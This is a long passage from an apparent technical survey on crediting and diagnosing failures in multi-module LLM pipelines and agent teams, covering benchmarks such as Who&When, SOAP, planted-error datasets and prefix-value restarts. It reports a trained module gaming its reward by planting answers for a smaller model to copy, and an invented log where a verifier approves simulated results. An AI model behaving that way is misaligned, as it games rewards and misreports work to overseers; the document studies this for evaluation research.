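| Recommending products | 21.21 | 21.89 | 24.24 | 99 |
| Medical questions | 57.46 | 67.93 | 69.13 | 500 |
| Biomedical search | 40.73 | 41.40 | 50.54 | 96 |
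| Questions requiring several facts | 33.80 | 44.90 | 50.48 | 100 |
| Writing code | 36.67 | 35.71 | 38.92 | 70 |

Only Optimas improved the systems in all five tasks. DSPy, a widely used prompt-tuning tool, raised the F1 of the question-answering pipeline by 11 points but lowered the accuracy of product recommendation from 21.21 to 18.18. LLMSelector came within 1.2 points of Optimas on the medical questions, but it needed about 2,800 runs of the whole system, several times as many as Optimas.

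Wu and colleagues put the average improvement over the best alternative at 11.92%. However, their calculation leaves out the untuned system for writing code, where it beat every other method, and the best competitor for recommending products. Including both lowers the average to about 10.6%. Most of the test sets are also small. In product recommendation, the gain over the untuned system amounts to three of the 99 users.

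The clearest evidence for local rewards is their accuracy in identifying which of two outputs from a module has the higher expected final score. They were right 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on the medical questions to 91% on code. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, was right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Developers who ask a language model which module's output is limiting the score should therefore check its answer against reruns of the pipeline.

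The rewards needed little data. On the question-answering pipeline, rewards trained on an eighth of the pairs were 93% as accurate as those trained on all of them. When Wu and colleagues tuned a module with local rewards of varying accuracy, the more accurate ones generally led to higher final scores. They also varied the number of passages the retriever fetched. The local reward was highest at 5 passages and the final score at 10, but the final scores at those two settings differed by only half a point.

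A local reward also picks up biases from the final score. One local reward learned to give higher scores to short outputs, and the tuned prompt included an instruction to be brief. Wu and colleagues attribute this to F1, which penalises extra words.

The final F1 showed no clear trend as the number of candidate prompts per step increased. It was 28 with 3 candidates, 19 with 5, 30 with 7 and 24 with 10. The number of candidates is unlikely to have caused this variation, and chance differences between tuning runs probably account for much of it.

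### Equal credit in a noisy market

A developer can divide the final score among the modules instead of learning a separate reward for each. *AEL* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) compares three ways of doing this for an agent that splits money among ten stocks. The agent has a planner, a set of 12 tools and a memory of earlier decisions. Its language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, stays fixed, but the agent learns which of several ways of using its memory works best, and more often chooses those with higher rewards.

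Each trading decision, or episode, receives a score *s* between −1 and 1, which Xu and colleagues convert to *r* = (*s* + 1)/2. The reward for module *m* combines this with the module's credit *g*ₘ:

reward = ½*r* + ½*g*ₘ, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Under equal credit, *g*ₘ is ⅓ for every module, so a module's reward rises and falls only with the final score. The second scheme, factored counterfactual credit, uses

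*g*ₘ = 0.2 × structural + 0.3 × counterfactual + 0.5 × Shapley.

Structural credit is calculated from the trace. For the tools, it is the number of correct signals minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. For memory, it is the share of retrieved entries marked as useful. Counterfactual credit is *s* − *s*₋ₘ, where *s*₋ₘ is the score with the module replaced by a default version, much like the difference rewards used in reinforcement learning. The Shapley value is calculated from all eight combinations of the three modules. In the third scheme, a language model assigns the credit.

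Xu and colleagues judge the results by the Sharpe ratio, where higher is better. It is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, scaled to a year.

| Credit scheme | Sharpe ratio, average of five trials |
|---|---|
| Equal credit | 2.13 |
| Credit assigned by a language model | 1.49 |
| Factored counterfactual credit | 1.04 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the more elaborate schemes add more noise than useful information. Comparing an episode with a counterfactual version of it removes the market movements common to both but adds the random variation of a second run.

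Another explanation is the agent's design. In the standard version, the planner and tools are fixed and only the use of memory changes, so the final score already shows which way of using memory works better, and there is little credit to divide. Equal credit might do worse if all three modules were learning at once. In *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026), where several agents learn together, credit based on each agent's contribution consistently outperformed an equal share of the team's reward.

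The final test was also very short, using only 28 of the 208 episodes, with 140 used for training and 40 for validation. Xu and colleagues annualise the returns by assuming four a day, or 1,008 a year, so 28 episodes cover about seven trading days. If the returns are independent, a yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from 28 of them has a standard error of about √(1008/28) = 6, far larger than any difference in the table. All the schemes traded on the same days, which cancels part of this error when they are compared, but their ranking could still be different in another week.

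The differences between the schemes are also uncertain with only five trials. The standard deviation between trials was 0.47 with equal credit and 0.96 for a version of the agent without reflection, the step in which a language model explains recent failures. If results with credit from a language model varied as much as that version's, the standard error of their difference from equal credit would be about 0.48. The observed difference of 0.64 could then easily be due to chance. With the same standard error, even the difference of 1.09 for factored counterfactual credit would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

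The published figures also disagree. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues give the score for credit from a language model as 1.37, and as −0.53 after they fixed errors in the credit code. The corresponding figure for factored counterfactual credit is −0.07. Before the fixes, the three schemes scored much closer together, with 1.96 for equal credit, 1.87 for credit from a language model and 1.51 for factored counterfactual credit. Equal credit scored highest every time, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

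### How many runs a comparison needs

Noise is a problem even for a developer who only wants to know whether one change helped. Suppose a pipeline succeeds on 70% of questions and a new prompt would raise this to 75%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the prompt makes no difference. If each version runs on its own random sample of questions, the number of runs for each version is

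*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 runs for each version. A common correction for the fact that successes come in whole numbers raises this to nearly 1,300.

Running both versions on the same questions can reduce the number greatly, because questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise. Let *b* be the share of questions that only the new version gets right, and *c* the share that only the old version gets right. The number of questions is then approximately

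*n* = 7.85 × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)².

In each row below, the new version is 5 points better:

| Only the new version is right | Only the old version is right | Questions needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 17.5% | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 | 940 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 | 620 |

In the top row, success with one version is unrelated to success with the other, so pairing saves nothing. Random variation in the models' outputs also limits the saving. If a pipeline answers a particular question correctly 90% of the time, then in 18% of pairs of runs of the same version, one run will be right and the other wrong. Reusing the saved outputs of the modules before the changed one removes their share of this variation and saves money. In a three-module pipeline, testing a change to the last module then costs about a third as much per question as a full run.

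Testing more modules requires still more runs. If a developer tests one useless change to each of five modules at a 5% threshold, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Lowering the threshold for each test to 1% keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but each version then needs about 1,860 runs, or about 11,000 in total for the original and five changed versions. If every version answers the same questions, and disagreement is at the level in the bottom row of the table, the total falls to about 2,800.

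Measuring interactions between repairs takes even more runs. To find out whether two repairs together gain 5 points more than the sum of their separate gains, the developer must compare four versions. Without pairing, each version needs about 2,500 runs, or 10,000 in all.

Optimas uses only 20 validation questions, which is very few by this standard. Suppose each answer is right or wrong and the two versions disagree on 10% of questions, as in the bottom row. A change that improves the pipeline by 5 points would then pass the check 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a change that has no effect and 12% for one that makes the pipeline 5 points worse. One accepted change is therefore weak evidence that the module was at fault, although the local rewards screen out many poor changes before this check and a large improvement is much easier to detect.

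### Gains from modules that abandon their roles

A large, reliable gain in the final score may not mean that a module has become better at its job. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a pipeline in which one model splits a hard question into simpler ones and a much smaller model answers them. They rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose by 31 points to 55%, but the share of sub-questions that contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. The larger model was increasingly solving the problem itself and passing the answer to the smaller one to copy.

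In Cao and colleagues' other pipeline, a reader was supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. After training, its overall accuracy was higher, but it relied more on what it remembered. They tested this by altering the passages to imply the opposite answer. For example, when the question was whether two Californian mountains were in the same state, they moved one to Nevada. Before training, the reader's answer followed the altered passage 86% of the time. Afterwards it did so less than 60% of the time, and a reader that ignored the passage would have given the same answer as the passage about 51% of the time.

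Their remedy measures how much a module's role instructions affect each possible next word *v*:

*u*(*v*) = log *p*(*v* | role instructions) − log *p*(*v* | neutral instructions).

During training, a penalty keeps these effects close to what they were at the start. With the penalty, the first pipeline planted answers no more often than before training, but accuracy rose by only 5.7 points. On average across three trials, 86% of the original gain disappeared. Some of that loss may be a side effect of the penalty. A stronger penalty reduced planted answers further, yet accuracy reached 35%, compared with about 30% in the main test. If training started from the same accuracy in both tests, the loss with the stronger penalty would be closer to 65%.

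Optimas could encourage the same behaviour. A sub-question that contains the answer leads to a higher final score, so a local reward that orders outputs by expected final score should rank it higher. A substitution test can then mislead too. On questions where the small model only has to copy the answer, replacing it with a perfect model would add little to the final score, so the small model would look far more capable than it is.

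## Failed teams of language-model agents: naming the culprit from the record

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developer often has the complete log of the run. Tuning the team against its average score will not explain that one failure, so someone has to read the log, which can be hundreds of steps long. Researchers have tried giving this work to another language model, called a judge. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for such judges.

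Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, all on questions meant for general-purpose assistants. Magentic-One, a fixed team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run programs, produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a new group of experts for each question. The 127 systems are therefore variations on two designs, and the results may not carry over to other designs.

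### The earliest decisive error

For each failed run, Who&When labels the agent and step of the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded without it. Experts assigned the labels by reading the logs, so each label depends on their estimate of whether the run would have succeeded without the error. Later studies have rerun agents to check such estimates.

Zhang and colleagues questioned the judge in three ways:

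- The judge reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step.
- The judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers decisive.
- The judge says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left. This is binary search.

A judge that reads the whole log at once can overlook a detail if the log is long. A judge that reads step by step must decide whether to blame each step before seeing what it led to, and the search ends at the first step it blames, even wrongly. If it wrongly blames 5% of innocent steps, it will reach an error at step 20 only 38% of the time. Binary search needs only five answers for a log of 32 steps, but one wrong answer permanently rules out the faulty step. If each answer is independently right 80% of the time, the search finds the faulty step only 33% of the time. Binary search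 worked for the chain of inverters because an engineer could measure the value at the midpoint, but the judge has no such measurement.

The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of the failures and the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. A random guess at the step is right one time in ten on a CaptainAgent log of median length (ten steps) and about one time in 32 on a typical Magentic-One log. The agent is easier to name than the step because a team has far fewer agents than its log has steps.

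In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in the Magentic-One logs. In 26 of the 58 runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator, which stopped the team. In 25 of these, the program that ran the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. According to the Who&When labels, the orchestrator was at fault in four of the 25 runs and other agents, mostly the one that browses the web, in 21.

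Those labels may still be right, because an agent may have made a serious error before the crash. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs in full, 88 of them from Who&When, and it never recorded a crash as the first fault. But nobody knows whether the teams would have corrected their earlier errors if the filter had let them continue.

### What fuller traces add

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. If an agent searches for the wrong person, it may have misread its instructions or followed them exactly, and the log may not show which. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When are too ambiguous for a developer to attribute reliably from such a log.

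The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full traces from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent for programming tasks, and its planning and tool-using parts count as modules. Each trace includes the inputs to every step and metadata such as the agents' instructions, their tools and the design of the system. The researchers gave a judge different amounts of this material. They also gave the judge the correct answer to each task and let it search the trace instead of reading from start to finish.

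| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* describes the rise in step accuracy from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement. Removing the inputs lowers step accuracy by 11 points and removing the metadata lowers it by 7, but removing both lowers it by only 13, so the two partly duplicate each other. Knowing the correct answer matters less, since a judge with the full trace still finds the faulty step in 26% of failures without it. The judge reached the highest step accuracy in these tests, 33%, when it could also restart the system to check its diagnoses.

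Human experts do not agree perfectly on these traces either. The paper measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Before they discussed the difficult cases, they scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

The evidence that a judge needs is often in the trace. According to Wang and colleagues' annotations, something that contradicted the error appeared before the failure in 68 of the 95 failed runs. The agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. These figures also come from the language model that read the runs, and Wang and colleagues have not yet compared its annotations with human ones.

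### Training on failures without marked steps

Developers can collect failed runs automatically, but an expert has to mark the decisive step in each one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOAP, a method that learns from unmarked failed runs.

SOAP passes the logs through a language model and averages the values that the model computes internally for the words of each step. This turns each step into a list of numbers, or vector. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the directions in which these vectors usually vary mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a range of these directions and gives step *t* the score

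*S*(*t*) = 1 / (*q*(*t*) + ε),

where *q*(*t*) is the average squared length of the step's vector along the selected directions, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the ordinary pattern poorly has a low *q* and a high score.

The highest score often belongs to a consequence of the error. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the team spent later steps trying to recover. SOAP therefore passes some of each step's score back to the earlier steps it depended on:

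*S̃*(*i*) = *S*(*i*) + γ × Σ *w*(*i*, *t*) *S*(*t*) / Σ *w*(*i*, *t*),

where both sums run over the steps *t* after *i*. The weight *w*(*i*, *t*) is the share of attention that the model pays to step *i*, among the earlier steps, when it processes step *t*. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much score SOAP passes back.

Suppose γ is 1 and the scores in a log before this correction are 1 for a plan, 2 for a wrong click, 1 for a harmless note and 3 for a failed retry. The note depends on the plan (0.8) and the click (0.2). The retry depends on the click (0.8), the plan (0.1) and the note (0.1).

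| Step | First score | Passed back from later steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2. Wrong click | 2 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 3. Harmless note | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 4. Failed retry | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |

The wrong click now ranks first instead of the retry. But the note comes a close second, although the retry hardly depended on it. The formula divides by the total weight, so a step followed by only one other step receives the later step's full score, however weak the connection between them.

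Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared SOAP with other methods, including ErrorProbe, in which one model proposes a diagnosis and another checks it, and the three methods from Who&When. No method was given the correct answer to the task. The table shows the percentage of logs in which each method found the labelled step. SOAP used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and the others in the table used GPT-4o.

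| Method | Who&When, CaptainAgent | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 14.8 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| Step by step | 20.6 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Binary search | 22.2 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| ErrorProbe | 38.6 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

SOAP still needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled logs, kept separate from the test logs, to choose the range of directions, γ and which layers of the model to read. For the Magentic-One part of Who&When, they had about 12 logs for choosing these settings and 29 for each test. SOAP's lead of 12.7 points there is a difference of fewer than four logs per test.

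Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. In this comparison, a judge model that read the whole log at once found the step in 5.8% of the Magentic-One failures from TraceElephant. In the benchmark's own tests, which also withheld the correct answer from the judge, the same method found it in 23.1%. The difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods in the table, and may be due to the judge model or to how much of each trace it received.

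### Failures made on purpose

Another way to get labels is to cause the failures. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, 67 times as many as Who&When, covering text, images and video. Its developers made each one from a successful run:

1. Replay the successful run exactly, up to a chosen step.
2. At that step, add an instruction to the agent's prompt that leads it to make an error.
3. Let the agent continue from there.
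4. Keep the run only if it now fails.

*ReCast* (2026) lists 15 agent systems and 18 kinds of error in the benchmark, including errors of perception, planning and coordination. The developers know where they planted each error and that the original run succeeded, so the label no longer depends on an expert's estimate.

Planting an error still involves some assumptions. If the agent would have failed from the chosen step one time in five anyway, a harmless planted error would pass the final check one time in five. The planted error also may not be the only but-for cause, since a later agent could have caught it. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in the benchmark have more than one acceptable answer.

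Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Before testing judges, *BLADE* (2026) removes data that directly reveals where the developers planted each error, but the text of the log may still contain clues.

### Clues left by planted errors

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether a method could find the planted step without comparing it with the rest of the run. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step by the words it contains, without access to the task or the other steps, and picks the step with the highest score.

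The main test used 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. Each run has 30 steps. In one run, the agent declares that a book is ready to put in its place, although an earlier step recorded that the book was not there. A person would have to compare the two steps to recognise the mistake. The classifier found the planted step in all 311 runs, including this one, always on tasks it had not seen in training. It relied most on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". In smolagents, another system in the benchmark, it found 95.2% of the planted steps from the agent's written reasoning alone.

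ALFAgent's logs contain a second clue, which can be used without interpreting the text. The steps resumed after the planted error have no recorded reasoning, so picking the last step with any reasoning correctly identifies the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs.

To test whether judges use this second clue, Xu and Gao had another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fill the empty steps after the error with reasoning about the task. The error stayed where it was, but the reasoning now continued to the end.

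| Method | Right step in the original logs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Word classifier | 100% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | 31–36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | 98–99 |

The classifier cannot see where the reasoning stops, so its 9-point loss shows how much the added text can lower a score for other reasons. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost no more than that, so their scores of just under 60% do not seem to depend on the second clue. Rewording the planted step also barely changed their scores, although the classifier could still find most of the reworded steps. The audit gives no sign that the two judges took these shortcuts, but it does not prove that they understood the failures.

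The judges trained on the benchmark's labels did depend on the second clue. They scored almost perfectly on the original logs, which would have put them 41 points above GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard. On ordinary logs, where reasoning continues after an error, the smaller judge would probably pick the wrong step nearly every time.

Training on planted errors can still be useful if the test uses natural ones. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained partly on failures caused by planted errors and partly on failed runs replayed with changes to find the decisive error. The judge beat much larger models by up to 18.18% on Who&When. That benchmark's errors occurred naturally, so clues left by planting cannot explain the result.

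The mix of natural and planted failures can also decide which method appears better. Xu and Gao examined AFTraj, a benchmark with 55 natural and 108 planted failures in its test set:

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

GPT-4.1 would have won clearly if the test had included more natural failures. The type of task may explain part of the difference between planted and natural failures, because every programming failure in the test was planted and most tool-use failures were natural. However, in a separate comparison within tool-use tasks, the words in a step helped a classifier identify planted errors but not natural ones when it already had the step's position, length and format.

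### One culprit, several, or a badly designed team

All these scores assume that the label is correct. Naming a single culprit is practical because a developer has to start somewhere, and fixing a later mistake may leave its source in place. The definition in Who&When also implies something testable, that the run would have succeeded if this one step had been corrected.

But some failures have no decisive step. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also led to the failure. If either fault alone is enough to spoil the answer, correcting one leaves the other, so neither is decisive under the definition. A slightly different definition can also identify a different step. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, whether or not correcting it alone would have saved the run. In the 88 runs from Who&When, they chose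 the labelled step in 40, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is the search for a single culprit. The researchers hired three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 logs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, and to write what the agent should have done instead. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept a team that started by writing a program. The researchers keep all the answers and rank each step by the share of experts who marked it.

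They report that language models, asked several times about the same log, find many of the steps that different experts marked and give similar reasons. They conclude that the models are capable enough and that judges scored badly on Who&When because of the benchmark's assumptions. Those assumptions probably explain only part of the low scores. If the experts agreed in at least 40% of cases, a judge as good as they are should match a single label far more often than 14% of the time. SOAP and ErrorProbe also scored much higher than the original methods on the same single labels. And in Who&When Pro, where the errors were planted deliberately, GPT-4.1 still missed the error in four out of ten of the ALFAgent runs.

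Accepting several culprits also makes it easier to score well by accusing too many agents. Xu and Gao show this with Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to identify the set of faulty agents in a conversation. Naming every agent scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counts, naming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

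MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, classifies failures by kind and does not look for a faulty step. According to *MASIF* (2026), they analysed 1,642 traces from seven systems and identified 14 kinds of failure, including unclear specifications, agents that work at cross purposes and inadequate checking. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises their work as showing that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. If so, replacing one agent with a better one will often not help, and a label that must name an agent will hide the problem in coordination or design.

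Missing coordination is also hard for judges to detect. In *VerifyMAS* (2026), every model tested had difficulty recognising it, while open contradictions and agents stepping outside their roles were generally easier to recognise. One possible reason is that when an agent fails to send a message it should have sent, the log contains no sentence to point to.

The following log is invented, but its errors resemble ones that Wang and colleagues found in real runs. A user asks which gyms are within 200 metres of a park.

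| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Forms a team of a programmer and a verifier, neither of which can browse the web |
| 2 | Programmer | Writes a program to get distances from a map service, with a placeholder where the access key should be |
| 3 | Programmer | Runs the program, which falls back on simulated distances, and reports three gyms |
| 4 | Verifier | Notes that the distances are simulated but approves the list |
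| 5 | Manager | Gives the three gyms as the final answer, which is wrong |

Suppose first that the manager can add agents during the run, and would call in a web browser if anyone reported a problem. Correcting any of the first four steps would then save the run. Under the Who&When definition, the culprit is the earliest of these steps that counts as an error. An expert who thinks the team should have looked up the addresses on the web would name the manager at step 1. An expert who thinks a program was acceptable would name the programmer at step 2. These experts disagree only about strategy, as In and colleagues describe. Under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the culprit is the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until the verifier approved the list. Three careful readers could therefore name three different agents, and a benchmark with one label would count two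 of them as wrong.

Suppose that the manager cannot change the team after forming it. A more honest programmer or a stricter verifier would then only have turned a wrong answer into no answer, so the only remaining but-for cause is the manager's choice at step 1. If the manager had no web browser to choose, that choice is not a but-for cause either, and no agent could have made the run succeed. The fault would then lie in the team's design, and the remedy would be to give the team a browser or a working key. MAST allows for this kind of fault, but a search for one guilty agent would miss it.

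The developer would not have found that remedy directly from MAST's categories, though. The log fits "incorrect verification", a category Wang and colleagues assigned to 44 of their 95 runs. Among those 44, the original fault was a wrong decision in 16, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. Installing a better verifier in each case would leave all of these original faults in place.

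Experts agree much more closely on the broader question of whether the agent or the task itself was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of programming tasks, people classified each failure this way, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the gym question, a developer could likewise first check the list of tools in a full trace to find out whether this team had the means to answer it. The trace would not show whether the manager would have called in a web browser after a rejection, because the verifier never rejected anything.

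## Failed agent runs restarted from the middle

Part of the diagnosis in the gym example depended on what the manager would have done if the verifier had rejected the list, which no log could show. An overseer who can restart the run can find out by repeatedly restoring the system to its state before some step and letting the agents continue. Each continuation only passes or fails, but comparing the success rates from different points shows where in the run the chance of success disappeared.

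Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, turn this idea into a measurement. Let *h*ₜ be the history after *t* steps, meaning the task and every action and observation so far. If the agent may take at most *B* steps, the prefix value of *h*ₜ is

*V*(*h*ₜ) = Pr(success | the agent continues from *h*ₜ with *B* − *t* steps left).

Before the first step, *V*(*h*₀) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, *p*. After the last step of a failed run, *V*(*h*_T) is 0. The drop at step *t* is

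Δₜ = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ).

The drops on a failed run add up to *p*, because all the values between the first and the last cancel, leaving *V*(*h*₀) − *V*(*h*_T) = *p* − 0. Dividing each drop by *p* therefore gives each step's share of the loss.

### A six-step example

Suppose a coding agent fixes a certain bug in half of its attempts, and one attempt fails as follows. The figures are invented.

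| Step | Action | Chance of success afterwards | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Start | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Lists the files | 0.45 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 3 | Opens the wrong file and decides the bug is there | 0.15 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 4 | Runs a test that casts doubt on this | 0.20 | −0.05 | −10% |
| 5 | Edits the wrong file | 0.05 | 0.15 | 30% |
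| 6 | Submits the change | 0 | 0.05 | 10% |

The agent had already lost most of its chance of success before the edit at step 5, though someone reading the log might well blame that edit. The drop at step 4 is negative because the chance of success partly recovered there.

Like COMA, this method compares an action with the agent's own usual behaviour, so it misses habitual mistakes. If the agent always opened the wrong file, the success rate would not drop at step 3, and the only sign of the mistake would be a low success rate from the start.

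The values also show when to abandon a run. If a fresh attempt with the remaining steps would succeed 45% of the time, starting again after step 3 raises the chance of success from 15% to 45%. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step after which a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed by a margin they set at 10 percentage points.

### Where 47 coding runs went wrong

Shen and colleagues measured these curves on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. Their main agent used the language model Qwen3.6-27B and attempted 150 bugs eight times each, with up to 100 steps per attempt. It fixed 77 bugs every time and never fixed 28. Only the 21 bugs it fixed between two and six times were suitable for the study. Little can be learned from a failed run on a bug the agent almost never fixes, and bugs it nearly always fixes produce few failed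 runs.

To restore a run, the researchers started a fresh copy of the software environment and repeated the recorded commands. After each command, they checked that the output and the files matched the record and discarded the run at the first mismatch. Of the 94 runs they tried to restore, 70 (74%) passed. The others printed values that changed from one execution to the next.

This left 47 failed runs of the main agent. The researchers continued each run eight times from points five or ten steps apart. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they repeatedly halved the interval to narrow the drop to one step, then ran up to 32 continuations on each side of it. They also looked for a point of no return, after which they could be confident that the agent's chance of success was no more than 15%. Each failed run took 331 continuations on average.

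In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the drop in the chance of success. In the other 30, the drop was spread over several steps. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. In one run, the agent searched the files at step 6 and focused on the wrong class (a unit of the program's code), and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32.

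Four language models judged the same runs and marked the first mistake in each. Of their 162 labels, seven fell on the decisive step, the one with the largest drop in success rate. Another 67 came earlier and 88 came later. The researchers also measured the success rate before and after 95 labelled steps and found no drop at 64 of them, about two thirds.

The judges may still have identified real mistakes. They were told to find the first mistake, and an agent can make a mistake that doesn't lower its chance of success. The measured decisive step is also uncertain. In simulations based on the 47 curves, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time, so even a judge that always identified the true decisive step would often disagree with the measured one. With 16 continuations on each side of a label and a success rate near 30%, the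 difference in success rates has a standard error of about 16 points, which is enough to hide a small drop.

These uncertainties probably do not explain all of the disagreement, since seven out of 162 is only 4%. But the judges did better than chance. The best judge's chosen steps, together with one step on either side, covered 16% of the loss, compared with 4% for a random step.

Restarting at the measured restart point would raise the average success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting wherever a judge marked a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. One reason is that two of the judges marked mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs, so restarting there would throw away successes. The comparison favours the measured values because it assumes they would never trigger a restart in a run that was going to succeed. Shen and colleagues measured no curves for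 successful runs, so they could not check this assumption.

In a direct test of the restarts, the agent succeeded in 39% of 240 fresh attempts with only the remaining steps, while continuing the failed runs would have succeeded 26% of the time. For a second, weaker agent, the estimated gain from restarting was only 5 percentage points.

A developer would not run 331 continuations to decide whether to restart one run, but the curves can be used to test methods that need less computation. One is to look for a group of suspect steps, which may suit runs that fail gradually. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) finds a block of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a guaranteed probability, and restarts from the block's first step. Going back further than necessary wastes some work but is more likely to undo the error.

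### Changing one step and running on

On the 28 bugs that the main agent never fixed, the curve would be flat at or near zero, so there would be no drop to find. In such cases, an overseer can change something in the run before letting it continue. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits a plan or a message, and REFLECT (Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a message that describes a repair. Two other methods rely on chance variation in the agents' behaviour. *Causal Agent Replay* has the agent make one decision again, while *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reruns the whole task and compares the logs.

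| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | How the developers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | A plan or an instruction | Everything before the edit | Three continuations of each edited run |
| REFLECT | An added repair message | The recorded conversation before it | Placebo repairs and repairs at the wrong step |
| *Causal Agent Replay* | One decision and everything after it | All earlier actions | Synthetic runs with a known cause |
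| Ge and colleagues | The whole run | Only the task | Agreement with the human labels in Who&When |

Ma and colleagues mainly tested DoVer on Magentic-One, whose orchestrator often abandons one plan and makes another. They treat each plan and the steps that follow it as a separate trial, because each can contain its own decisive error. A language model proposes a fault in each trial and writes a corrected plan or instruction. The system then returns to a saved checkpoint, inserts the correction and continues. The researchers do this three times and classify the result:

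- If at least two continuations succeed, they count the diagnosis as confirmed.
- If the agents follow the correction in at least two continuations but make little or no progress, they count it as refuted.
- If the agents make clear progress without succeeding, they count it as partly confirmed, and they treat all other results as inconclusive.

On the easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, 27.5% of the edited trials succeeded. DoVer confirmed 35% of the diagnoses, refuted 24%, and was inconclusive on 29%. On the harder questions from Who&When, 17.6% of the edited trials succeeded, and about 60% of the diagnoses were inconclusive.

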